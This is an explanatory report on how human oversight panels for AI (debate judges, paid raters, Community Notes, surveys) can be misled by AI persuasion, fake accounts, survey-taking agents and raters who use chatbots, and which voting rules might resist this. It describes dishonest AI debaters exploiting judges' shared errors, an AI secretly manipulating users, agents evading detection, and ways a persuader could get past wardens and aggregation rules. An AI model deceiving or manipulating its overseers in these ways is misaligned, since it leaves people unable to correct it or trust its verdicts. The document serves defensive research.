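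Two features of the experiment may have made the techniques look stronger than they would be in a live debate. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent never got to point out a fallacy or object to the jargon, which is the protection that debate is supposed to offer. They also screened the debates on six AI models, keeping a technique only if it persuaded at least one model and turned none against that side. However, a real persuader could easily do the same screening, and could also invent evidence, which the debaters in this experiment weren't allowed to do.

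Even without these techniques, judges were right only 51% of the time. The innocent suspects were the ones readers of the original stories had most often suspected, so the false side had a good case. When judges are this evenly divided, a shift of a few percentage points can decide how a large panel votes.

Only 30% of people identified which side was using a technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, they were no better at finding the culprit, because they also resisted the technique when the side using it was right.

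Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order, but they used only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Differences between the stories could therefore explain the gap. If order does matter, an organiser can show each order to half of the panel, so that the two halves are biased in opposite directions.

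The two experiments gave different results on judges' confidence. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole sample. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the side that used a technique. Giving confident judges more votes would have helped in the first study but might have done harm in the second.

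### How much could rhetoric change a panel's verdict?

Neither study tested a large panel, but their combined results can illustrate how rhetoric might affect one. If 101 independent judges are each right 57.6% of the time, as in Carro and colleagues' single-judge debates, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If rhetoric then lowers each judge's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, to 49%, the majority is right about 42% of the time.

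These figures are rough, and not only because they combine different people and tasks. The 57.6% is an average over many questions, while a vote depends on item-level accuracy. Suppose instead that judges are right 70.2% of the time on half of the questions and 44.4% on the other half. Those were the rates after debate for people who had started with the true and the false general belief. The average is nearly the same as before, but the panel's results are very different:

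| Item-level accuracy before the shift | Correct majorities before | Correct majorities after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57.6% on every question | 94% | 42% |
| 70.2% on half, 44.4% on half | 56% | 50% |

In the second case, the panel starts out much less accurate, but the rhetoric does much less harm. The rhetoric can't overturn the large majorities on the easier questions, and the panel was already wrong on most of the harder ones. The damage depends on how many questions just over half of the judges would get right without the rhetoric. Carro and colleagues' data can't show how many there are, because the 324 people who judged the statement they had read about were spread over 100 pairs, or about three people per pair.

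### Debaters who look for shared mistakes

The researchers chose the claims in both experiments, but a dishonest AI could look for claims that its judges tend to get wrong. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) warns that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that diverse juries may reduce this risk but will fail where the jurors share a bias.

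Diversity among jurors could reduce a panel's errors. Suppose each of three jurors is reliably wrong on 10% of questions. If they are all wrong on the same questions, the majority is also wrong on 10%. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%, and with 11 such jurors this falls to about 0.03%. The dishonest debater then has far fewer claims to exploit, although it needs to find only one.

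The problem is worse in recursive debate. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) describes this as splitting a complex problem into simpler subproblems. Splitting could let people judge harder questions, but it also lets debaters influence which subproblems the judges see. If people are systematically wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, twenty questions picked at random would include at least one of these about 18% of the time. A debater that can steer the discussion might include one every time.

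UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes this point about steering and proposes a partial remedy. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace the human judges' answers with his own on a small fraction of questions, such as 1%. In theory, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive any human errors on that fraction of questions.

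The rule may also block true claims. A commenter on the proposal objected that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few answers that Alice's argument needs. Another asked how to choose the fraction when nobody can check the answers. The fraction also has to apply to the questions that trained debaters raise, and people may be wrong far more often on those than on ordinary questions.

AISI asks in its research agenda whether discussion before rating would improve the training signal, and whether small changes to a debate can produce large changes in the outcome. Early evidence from Carro and colleagues' discussion groups is discouraging on the first question, and the detective debates are a reason to worry about the second. To test whether diverse juries limit judge hacking, researchers could have a model search for false claims that fool one jury, then count how many also fool a jury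 with a different background.

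## False accounts and raters who hand the work to AI

A diverse jury protects a verdict only if its members are separate people who judge for themselves. One party may control many of the voting accounts, or real raters may paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. Either way, the organiser counts many votes that express a single opinion.

A block of votes for the wrong answer has the same effect as voters who copy a mistaken opinion leader, so the earlier limit of one vote in six applies when 60% of the genuine judges are right. If 100 genuine judges split 60–40 for the right answer, 21 false accounts can swing the result to the wrong answer by 61 votes to 60.

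Recruiting more genuine judges helps against false accounts. With 10,000 judges and the same split, the attacker needs 2,001 false accounts. Larger panels don't help against chatbot use, because new recruits will probably use chatbots as often as the old ones did. When a panel is checking an AI's work, a rater might paste the question into the same model that wrote the answer.

### Paid raters who use chatbots

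*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites an estimate from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) gave a similar task to 168 workers on Prolific, a marketplace aimed at researchers. Just over half of them copied text. A classifier identified 55% of the summaries by workers who copied text as AI-written, compared with 9% of those by workers who didn't. Overall, it identified about a third of the summaries as AI-written.

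Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so those rates may be higher than for rating tasks. Xu and Malkin instead used an ordinary opinion survey about drones, which 250 Americans took in July and August 2025. They checked typing, copying and wording for signs that AI had helped with at least one written answer. Under standard conditions, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of those accounts may have had the same owner.

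Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin couldn't tell someone who had polished their own answer from someone who had let a model write it. They found no sign of AI use among another 50 Prolific participants whom they asked not to use it, but a fall from four people to none could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

Allen and colleagues used Mechanical Turk to recruit raters for Facebook's 207 articles before ChatGPT existed. If they had repeated the study there in 2025, they might have collected mostly chatbots' ratings of the headlines.

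### AI agents that answer alone

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys without human help, whereas a person using a chatbot still has to open the survey. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless respondents.

Westwood gave the agent 300 invented identities that varied in age, income, party and home state. When asked to name America's main military rival, the agent named China under 86% of them. After Westwood added a one-line instruction never to be negative about China, that fell to 12%. A crowd of such accounts would look diverse, but one person would control how it voted.

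A few false responses can change the result when opinion is evenly split. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. Those polls had about 1,600 respondents each. A panel with a clear majority would be much harder to reverse.

*Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey, advertised partly on social media, that received 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

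The best measurements of how common AI agents are come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that separated the two groups well. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one. The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms:

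| Platform | Respondents who failed a test | Share of votes for the right answer in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prolific | 6.0% | 56% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 55% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 54% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 53% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 51% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% | 48% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 35% |

The last column, calculated from their figures, assumes that 60% of the other respondents are right and that everyone who failed a test is an AI giving the same wrong answer. The true figures are probably better, because people can also fail by pasting text or looking up answers. The samples were small (76 to 205 people), so chance could have put Clickworker and Qualtrics on either side of 50%. Mechanical Turk is well below 50%, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

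Zhang and colleagues note that these tests may also miss people who only partly rely on a chatbot. The most effective test analysed typing, so an organiser who asks only for clicks on "helpful" or "not helpful" would have less evidence for detecting AI use.

Zhang and colleagues' tests caught an improved version of Westwood's agent every time it worked alone, although Westwood had argued that agents like his had made most existing checks obsolete. The only agent that escaped detection was one whose designer knew all the tests. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so it would not suit someone who wants the money, but someone who wants to change a verdict might accept the loss.

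Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study with much lower figures. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon. He thinks even the flagged responses came from crude scripted bots, because the answers were poor. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders examine its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger, though two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific.

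Zhang and colleagues found that the failure rate of Prolific's participants was statistically indistinguishable from that of people tested in person. This supports Prolific's claim about its own participants, but not such low figures for the whole industry.

Dishonest people may still be a bigger problem than AI agents. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a trade in Mechanical Turk worker identities on Facebook, and research that found apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who wanted the pay. If such people answer at random, they bring a majority vote closer to 50–50 but don't reverse it. Agents would do more damage, because a block of them that all give the same answer can reverse the result.

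### Organised raters on Community Notes

Volunteers on Community Notes aren't paid for their ratings, but some want to control which notes appear. They can do this without false accounts if they persuade enough real users to vote together.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day, although displayed notes sometimes disappear without any campaign. The journalists found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and a second one. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* found that a group of X users worked together to remove notes from posts by Conservative Party accounts during Britain's 2024 election. Notes disappeared unusually often from 84 posts.

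In real data, nobody knows for certain which notes deserve to appear or which raters are honest. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore ran X's published code on simulated ratings. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each note a true level of helpfulness, and copied the number of ratings per note and per rater from X's data.

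Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm hid 30% to 40% of the helpful notes under favourable settings and more than 40% under most others. In a smaller simulation where every rater rated every note, it hid only 1.3%. The two simulations differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that a shortage of ratings causes much of the loss.

Truong and colleagues then added raters who acted in bad faith by voting down notes that deserved to appear. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the algorithm hid every helpful note and displayed only unhelpful ones. X's code drops raters who disagree too often with the final verdicts, which removed most of the bad-faith raters while they were rare. Above roughly 12%, there were enough of them to change the verdicts, so they no longer disagreed often enough to be dropped.

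When the bad-faith raters targeted only notes from one side of the political scale, they had to make up about 20% of all raters to hide every helpful note on that side. The other side's notes were unaffected. In the least favourable conditions, with polarised raters who chose notes according to their politics, a bad-faith share of about 5% was enough to hide 90% of the targeted notes.

These percentages describe a simulated population, not X's users. Truong and colleagues assumed that bad-faith raters always knew which notes deserved to appear, but real bad-faith raters wouldn't always know this. X's live system also has safeguards that the simulation left out, including checks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar. 12% of the 1.15 million raters in X's data would be about 138,000 people, far more than in any known campaign.

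An attacker who wants to get a single poor note displayed needs far fewer accounts. X's scoring formula resists a flood of votes from one political camp, but *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Stanford University and X, showed that coordinated accounts could feign agreement between camps. In X's historical data, up to 10.7% of lower-rated notes could have passed the threshold for display with fewer than ten added ratings.

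That figure applies to the core formula without X's other defences. The researchers never manipulated a live note, and X introduced countermeasures before they published. A poor note that did appear would also attract more readers, some of whom might vote it back down.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make agreement easier to fake. They describe "swarms" of AI-run accounts that keep the same identities over time, adapt to the people they meet and appear to agree across political divides. Bridging treats that kind of agreement as evidence that a note is good. Besides casting their own votes, the false accounts could sway genuine raters, who may change their minds when an opinion seems popular.

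This is a forecast, and past campaigns give some reason to doubt it. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 operation, and that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that human labour limited what the operation could do and that AI largely removes this limit.

### What safeguards cost

Identity checks make false accounts more expensive. X already requires raters to verify a phone number, and Selvam and colleagues estimate that maintaining accounts is an attacker's main expense. Stricter checks would raise that expense further but also turn away genuine contributors. Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely. Platforms could let people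 verify themselves and still post anonymously, but someone could hijack a verified account.

Identity checks also do little about raters who use chatbots. Westwood points out that these checks can confirm that a person started a survey but not that the same person finished it. Prolific advertises "ID-checked participants", yet 45% of the Prolific participants in a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, so that figure is an upper limit on this kind of AI use.

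Choosing raters at random stops an attacker from sending every account to the same question. Suppose someone controls 50 accounts among 100,000 raters, and 60 honest people rate a note. If anyone may rate it, the attacker can cast 50 of the 110 votes, or 45%. A random panel of 110 would usually include none of the attacker's accounts. But random selection can't help when raters throughout the pool use AI, because a random panel from Mechanical Turk would contain, on average, the same share of AI answers as the whole platform.

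X has adopted a milder version that doesn't stop anyone from rating. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and blocks the note if this score differs too much from the overall one. Selvam and colleagues estimate that with a 1% sample, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts.

This check adds delay because X has to wait for enough of the people it asks to respond, and many notes already wait more than half a day. With only ten such ratings, the share who approve would typically be off by about 15 percentage points by chance, so a quick check can detect only large discrepancies.

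A supervised panel deals with both problems, because the organiser knows who the judges are and can watch them work. Westwood recommends recruiting people by postal address, using long-running panels whose members the organiser has vetted, or interviewing people face to face. Software that locks the screen could replace a supervisor, but it is impractical on phones, which many people use to take surveys. Recording what people type is cheaper, but it is intrusive when the questions are sensitive. Xu and Malkin did this with their participants' consent.

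Supervision also limits how many questions a panel can judge. Community Notes contributors wrote about 2,000 notes a day during the period R Street studied, too many for panels in a room to judge. An AI developer with a few hundred important questions could use supervised panels for all of them. With more questions, an organiser could give a supervised panel a random sample and see how often its verdicts differ from the online crowd's.

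## Aggregation rules and procedures that might resist persuasion

Supervision can ensure that judges are real people who do their own judging, but a persuasive argument can still mislead most of them. An organiser can respond by counting votes differently or by changing what judges see before they vote. Nearly all the evidence for these remedies comes from crowds that nobody was trying to mislead, so it may overstate how well they would work against a persuader that knows the aggregation rule.

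### Medians and trimmed means

A few extreme answers can distort a mean but barely affect a median. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six facts about Switzerland. Their mean estimate of the country's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, while the median was 130 and the true figure was 184. However, the median did not correct for the students' shared tendency to guess low, and it was too low on all six questions, by as much as 61%.

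The same limit applies to persuasion. Suppose a large panel's estimates centre on the truth and are typically off by 20. A persuader then gets some of the judges to report a figure 1,000 above the truth:

| Share of judges persuaded | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | 3 |
| 20% | 200 | 6 |
| 40% | 400 | 19 |
| 60% | 600 | 1,000 |

Once the persuader reaches more than half of the judges, the median does worse than the mean. A persuader that knows the median will be used can shift most judges' estimates by a believable amount, and the median will shift with them. It has no reason to push a few judges towards an absurd figure.

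A trimmed mean drops an equal number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study a setting where each judge reports "high" or "low" and the organiser turns the reports into a probability. Some judges are dishonest, know the truth, see everyone else's reports and work together. Guo and Kong prove that if there are at most k dishonest judges, dropping k reports from each end minimises the worst-case loss, measured as the distance between the forecast and the truth. The proof requires the share of dishonest judges to stay below a limit that depends on how informative the honest judges are.

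Honest judges who have fallen for an argument can do no more damage than these conspirators, so the guarantee covers them too. But it weakens quickly as the share of misled judges, γ, grows. Guo and Kong's bound on the extra loss grows in line with γ/(1 − 2γ), which is 16 times as large at 40% as at 10%. This expression doesn't depend on the number of judges, so enlarging the panel doesn't improve the guarantee if the share of misled judges stays the same.

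Trimming can't change the winner of a two-way vote. If the vote is 55 to 45 and the organiser drops 20 votes from each side, the result is 35 to 25.

### Giving confident judges more weight

If 60% of judges choose the wrong answer, the other 40% can win a confidence-weighted vote only if their votes carry more than 1.5 times as much weight on average. Such a large difference may be rare. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020), people predicted the results of American football games, elections and basketball games. Weighting votes by confidence gave the correct result for 120 of 216 football games, compared with 116.5 for a majority vote (counting a tie as half). The figures were 87.5 and 87 out of 110 for elections, and 304.5 and 306.5 out of 465 for basketball.

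No rule that uses only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even when the voters are perfectly rational. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) shows this with two yes-or-no questions that produce identical responses. On both, two-thirds of people vote yes with a confidence of 2/3, and one-third vote no with a confidence of 5/6, but the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other.

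Persuasion makes the problem worse when it raises confidence without raising accuracy, as it did in Jones and colleagues' first experiment. The organiser could use the confidence that judges reported before they saw the argument, which the persuader can't inflate. That would not help on questions where confident judges were wrong from the start.

Weighting votes by tested knowledge may work better than weighting them by self-assessed knowledge. In Rutchick and colleagues' football study, the majority vote of the people who did best on a knowledge quiz was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 53.9% for everyone. In the election study, the majority vote of those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" did slightly worse than that of the full sample. But nobody has shown that a knowledge quiz identifies people who can resist a capable AI.

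### Requiring a larger majority

An organiser can accept a verdict only when, say, two-thirds of the judges agree, and otherwise leave the question open. For 101 independent judges, that means 68 votes:

| Share of judges who tend to be right | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 60% | 8% | under 1% | 92% |
| 45% | under 1% | 1% | 99% |
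| 37% | under 1% | 21% | 79% |
| 30% | under 1% | 76% | 24% |

In the third row, a simple majority would be wrong 84% of the time, so the two-thirds rule gives good protection against an argument that misleads slightly more than half of the judges. The fourth row shows what would happen if every judge started out right and GPT-5 persuaded them as often as it did in Jones and colleagues' last experiment. A simple majority would nearly always be wrong, while the two-thirds rule would be wrong about a fifth of the time.

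The second row shows the drawback of the stricter rule, which usually gives no verdict even though a simple majority would be right 98% of the time. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in organisations. If every decision-maker must approve a proposal, fewer bad proposals get through, but fewer good ones do too.

If an undecided claim counts as rejected, a persuader can also block a true claim just by keeping its support below two-thirds. A claim that 80% of judges support would fail if slightly more than one in six of its supporters changed their minds. The rule is therefore safer when undecided claims go to experts, provided there are enough experts to handle them.

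### Surprisingly popular answers

A majority vote picks the wrong answer when most people share a mistake, even if a minority knows better. To address this, Prelec and colleagues ask each person for their own answer and for a prediction of what share of the others will give each answer. The rule then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the *surprisingly popular* answer.

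They illustrate it by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because the city is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. Since both groups predict many yes votes, "no" gets more votes than predicted and wins.

The mathematical argument compares two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People who know these percentages, but not which world they live in, will predict something between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, only 60% say yes, which is below the average prediction, so the rule rejects "yes" even though it won the vote.

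An AI's argument could produce a similar pattern. Suppose it fools 60% of the judges, who expect 80% of the panel to agree with them. The other 40% expect the argument to fool 70% of the panel. The average prediction for the wrong answer is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%

The wrong answer gets 60% of the votes, which is less than the average prediction, so it loses. But if the fooled judges expect 50% to agree with them, the average prediction falls to 58% and the wrong answer wins. With these numbers, the result changes when the fooled judges' prediction falls below about 53%.

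In experiments on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, the one study that recruited people through Mechanical Turk. Participants in that study mostly predicted fairly even splits. If everybody predicts 50–50, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

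Rutchick and colleagues' results suggest that the rule needs knowledgeable judges. Among all the students who predicted football games, it was the worst of the three rules, with 51.4% correct. Among those who scored highest on the knowledge quiz, it was the best, with 60.2%, but its lead over a majority vote was only 2.5 games out of 216, which could easily be chance. It also did best among basketball fans.

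Lay judges of AI arguments may find it especially hard to predict how others will vote. The theory assumes that people know roughly how others would vote if the claim were true and if it were false, but nobody has seen how a crowd reacts to an argument that a model has just written.

A persuader can also influence the predictions directly. By telling judges that most people get the question wrong, it can lead those it convinces to expect little agreement from others. A false answer can then win with a minority of votes. Suppose 40% of judges are persuaded of the false answer and predict that only 25% will choose it, while the other judges correctly predict 40%. The average prediction is 34%, which is below the answer's actual share of 40%, so the answer is surprisingly popular and wins, although a majority vote would have rejected it.

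Prelec and colleagues recognise that people might submit dishonest predictions to help their side. They suggest a payment scheme called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than people predicted. The scheme discourages lying, but it doesn't correct for judges who sincerely believe the persuader's account of what others think.

### Voting before discussion

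Judges can mislead one another even after the AI has finished. Lorenz and colleagues had their students answer each question five times, in groups of 12, and paid them for accurate estimates. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. Seeing other people's estimates made the students more confident and their answers much more alike, but didn't significantly reduce the group's error.

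Other experiments are more favourable. In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) found that exchanging estimates made a group's average more accurate when everyone was connected to the same number of people. When a few people had far more influence than the rest, the group's accuracy depended on theirs. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker and colleagues placed Democrats and Republicans in separate groups and asked them factual questions about divisive subjects such as unemployment under Barack Obama. People could revise their answers after seeing those of others in their own party. Individual answers became 35% more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Echo chambers may not be as dangerous as you think* (2019).

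These findings don't necessarily conflict. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They found that the effect of social influence depends on how concentrated the influence is and how people's first estimates are distributed. The 35% figure also refers to individuals, who can become more accurate without the crowd's average improving. Becker noted that the partisan groups wanted to be accurate, which may not be true of every group.

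A persuader could exploit a free discussion by winning over its most talkative members. But discussion can also expose a persuader that has told different judges different things. An organiser can limit the risk and keep some of the benefit by recording private votes, letting judges compare what the AI told them, and then holding another vote. If many judges switch, the organiser can check what changed their minds before accepting either result. This procedure doesn't help if all the judges read the same misleading text before the private vote.

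### Recording judgments before the AI's advice

An organiser can use an AI's knowledge without showing its answer to the judges. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice by recombining more than 41,000 human judgments from ten existing datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, news headlines and deepfake videos. Separate judgments were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. When a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, people who then saw the AI's advice adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers chose the correct answer 71% of the time.

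The result reverses when the AI is wrong. Separate judgments were then about 12 points less accurate than judgments made with AI advice and 17 points less accurate than those of one person working alone. When the AI disagreed with a correct first judge, tiebreakers rejected its wrong answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice and could keep their own answer.

Arithmetic explains much of this weakness. When the AI is wrong, the final answer is right only if both people are right. If each has a 70% chance of being right, that happens 49% of the time. When the AI is right, at least one of them must be right, which happens 91% of the time.

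The AIs in these datasets were right on 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. Based on the average gains and losses, separate judgments would beat AI advice whenever the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. But someone overseeing an AI wants to catch the cases where it is wrong. If the AI being judged supplies one of the answers, that answer also counts towards the verdict on its own work.

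These AIs also did not try to persuade anyone. Most gave only a prediction or a probability, although some also explained it. Separate judgments were clearly more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice. A capable persuader would probably make advice look worse, because people might keep fewer than 80% of their correct answers.

Separate judgments also help less when people and AIs make the same mistakes. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the same team varied how often human and AI decisions matched. When people and AIs made almost identical decisions, the procedure could no longer beat both the AI alone and a vote of three people. It also needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases in the ten datasets, so it takes more work than showing the AI's answer to one person.

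### Judges who never see the argument

Recording votes before an argument shows what people believed, but some may change their answers simply because they have had longer to think. To measure the effect of the argument itself, an organiser can randomly split judges into two groups and show the argument to only one. Liu and colleagues' quiz had a comparison group of this kind.

Suppose 62% of unexposed judges and 40% of exposed judges choose the same answer. With 100 people in each group, the 22-point gap is unlikely to be chance, because the margin of error is about 14 points. With 1,000 in each group, the margin is about four points. Adding judges therefore makes persuasion easier to detect, even when it can't make the exposed group's verdict more accurate.

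The gap can't show whether people had good reason to change their minds. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's true and false arguments shifted accuracy by similar amounts, so an organiser who didn't know the answers could hardly have told them apart by the gap. Using the unexposed group's verdict instead would discard good evidence along with bad, and on a technical question that group might only be guessing.

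If judges who saw the AI's arguments answer very differently from judges who didn't, the organiser can send those questions to experts. The organiser could also mix in questions with known answers to measure how often the AI's false arguments succeed. An AI that knew about these checks could argue honestly on questions that looked like tests, or shift judges' answers too little to be detected and concentrate on close votes. Unexposed judges are also hard to find if the arguments have already spread or judges ask the same model for help.

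### Sources and warnings

Judges who can look things up don't have to rely on the persuader's facts, but a web search may lead them to evidence the persuader has planted. The organiser could instead supply a fixed collection of reliable sources. That would be harder to tamper with, but any error in it would reach every judge.

An AI could also warn judges about manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people, who each made four decisions while talking to an AI: whom to hire, which files a coding assistant could open, which business plan to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the conversations, the AI secretly tried to steer them towards a particular choice. For some people, a weaker model called a *warden* read the conversation and sent them private warnings, which they could ignore.

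Averaged across tasks, the manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. If those rates applied to a vote on a single question, the warden would turn a large majority for the AI's choice into a large majority against it. In the hiring task, however, the warden lowered the success rate by only 19 percentage points, which could be due to chance and would leave a vote fairly close.

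The warden also made people less willing to follow honest advice. Honest AIs succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden present, partly because the warden wrongly flagged discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. A drop of that size would reduce a correct majority of 57% to a minority of 48%.

In simulations where AI models stood in for people, wardens reduced manipulation from 34.7% of conversations to 12.3% overall. A warden no more capable than the model it was protecting still reduced it to 13.5%. This result is encouraging for lay panels, whose organisers may not have a trusted model as strong as the persuader. Instructing the simulated judges to be sceptical also worked well, though several wardens did better.

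Wachowiak and colleagues didn't train the persuader to get past the warden. A persuader with access to the warden's model could test arguments until one got past it. If a thousand judges rely on one warden, its mistakes also become a new source of shared error. Using several wardens would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and models often make the same ones.

### The remedies compared

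The remedies affect the three routes to shared error differently:

| Remedy | One message for everyone | Coordinated separate messages | Advice from the same few models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median or trimmed mean | Helps only if most judges resist | Little help, because the persuader can target just over half | Helps only if most judges resist |
| Confidence weighting | Harmful if the message makes misled judges surer | Harmful for the same reason | Harmful if the models give wrong answers convincingly |
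| Two-thirds majority | Stops small majorities for a false answer | Forces the persuader to mislead more judges each time | Stops small majorities for a false answer |
| Surprisingly popular vote | Helps if judges know how persuasive the message is | The persuader can also mislead judges about one another's views | Helps if judges know how many others will get the same advice |
| Private vote, then discussion | Little help, because everyone has the same message | Exposes conflicting messages | Little help if the models agree |
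| Judgments recorded before AI advice | Protects the first votes | Protects the first votes | Protects the first votes, but people and models may still share errors |
| Unexposed comparison group | Detects a shift but not whether it is justified | Detects a shift but not whether it is justified | Works only if the group avoids those models |
| AI warnings | May help, but a wrong warning can mislead everyone | May miss coordination if it sees only one conversation | Adds another shared model |
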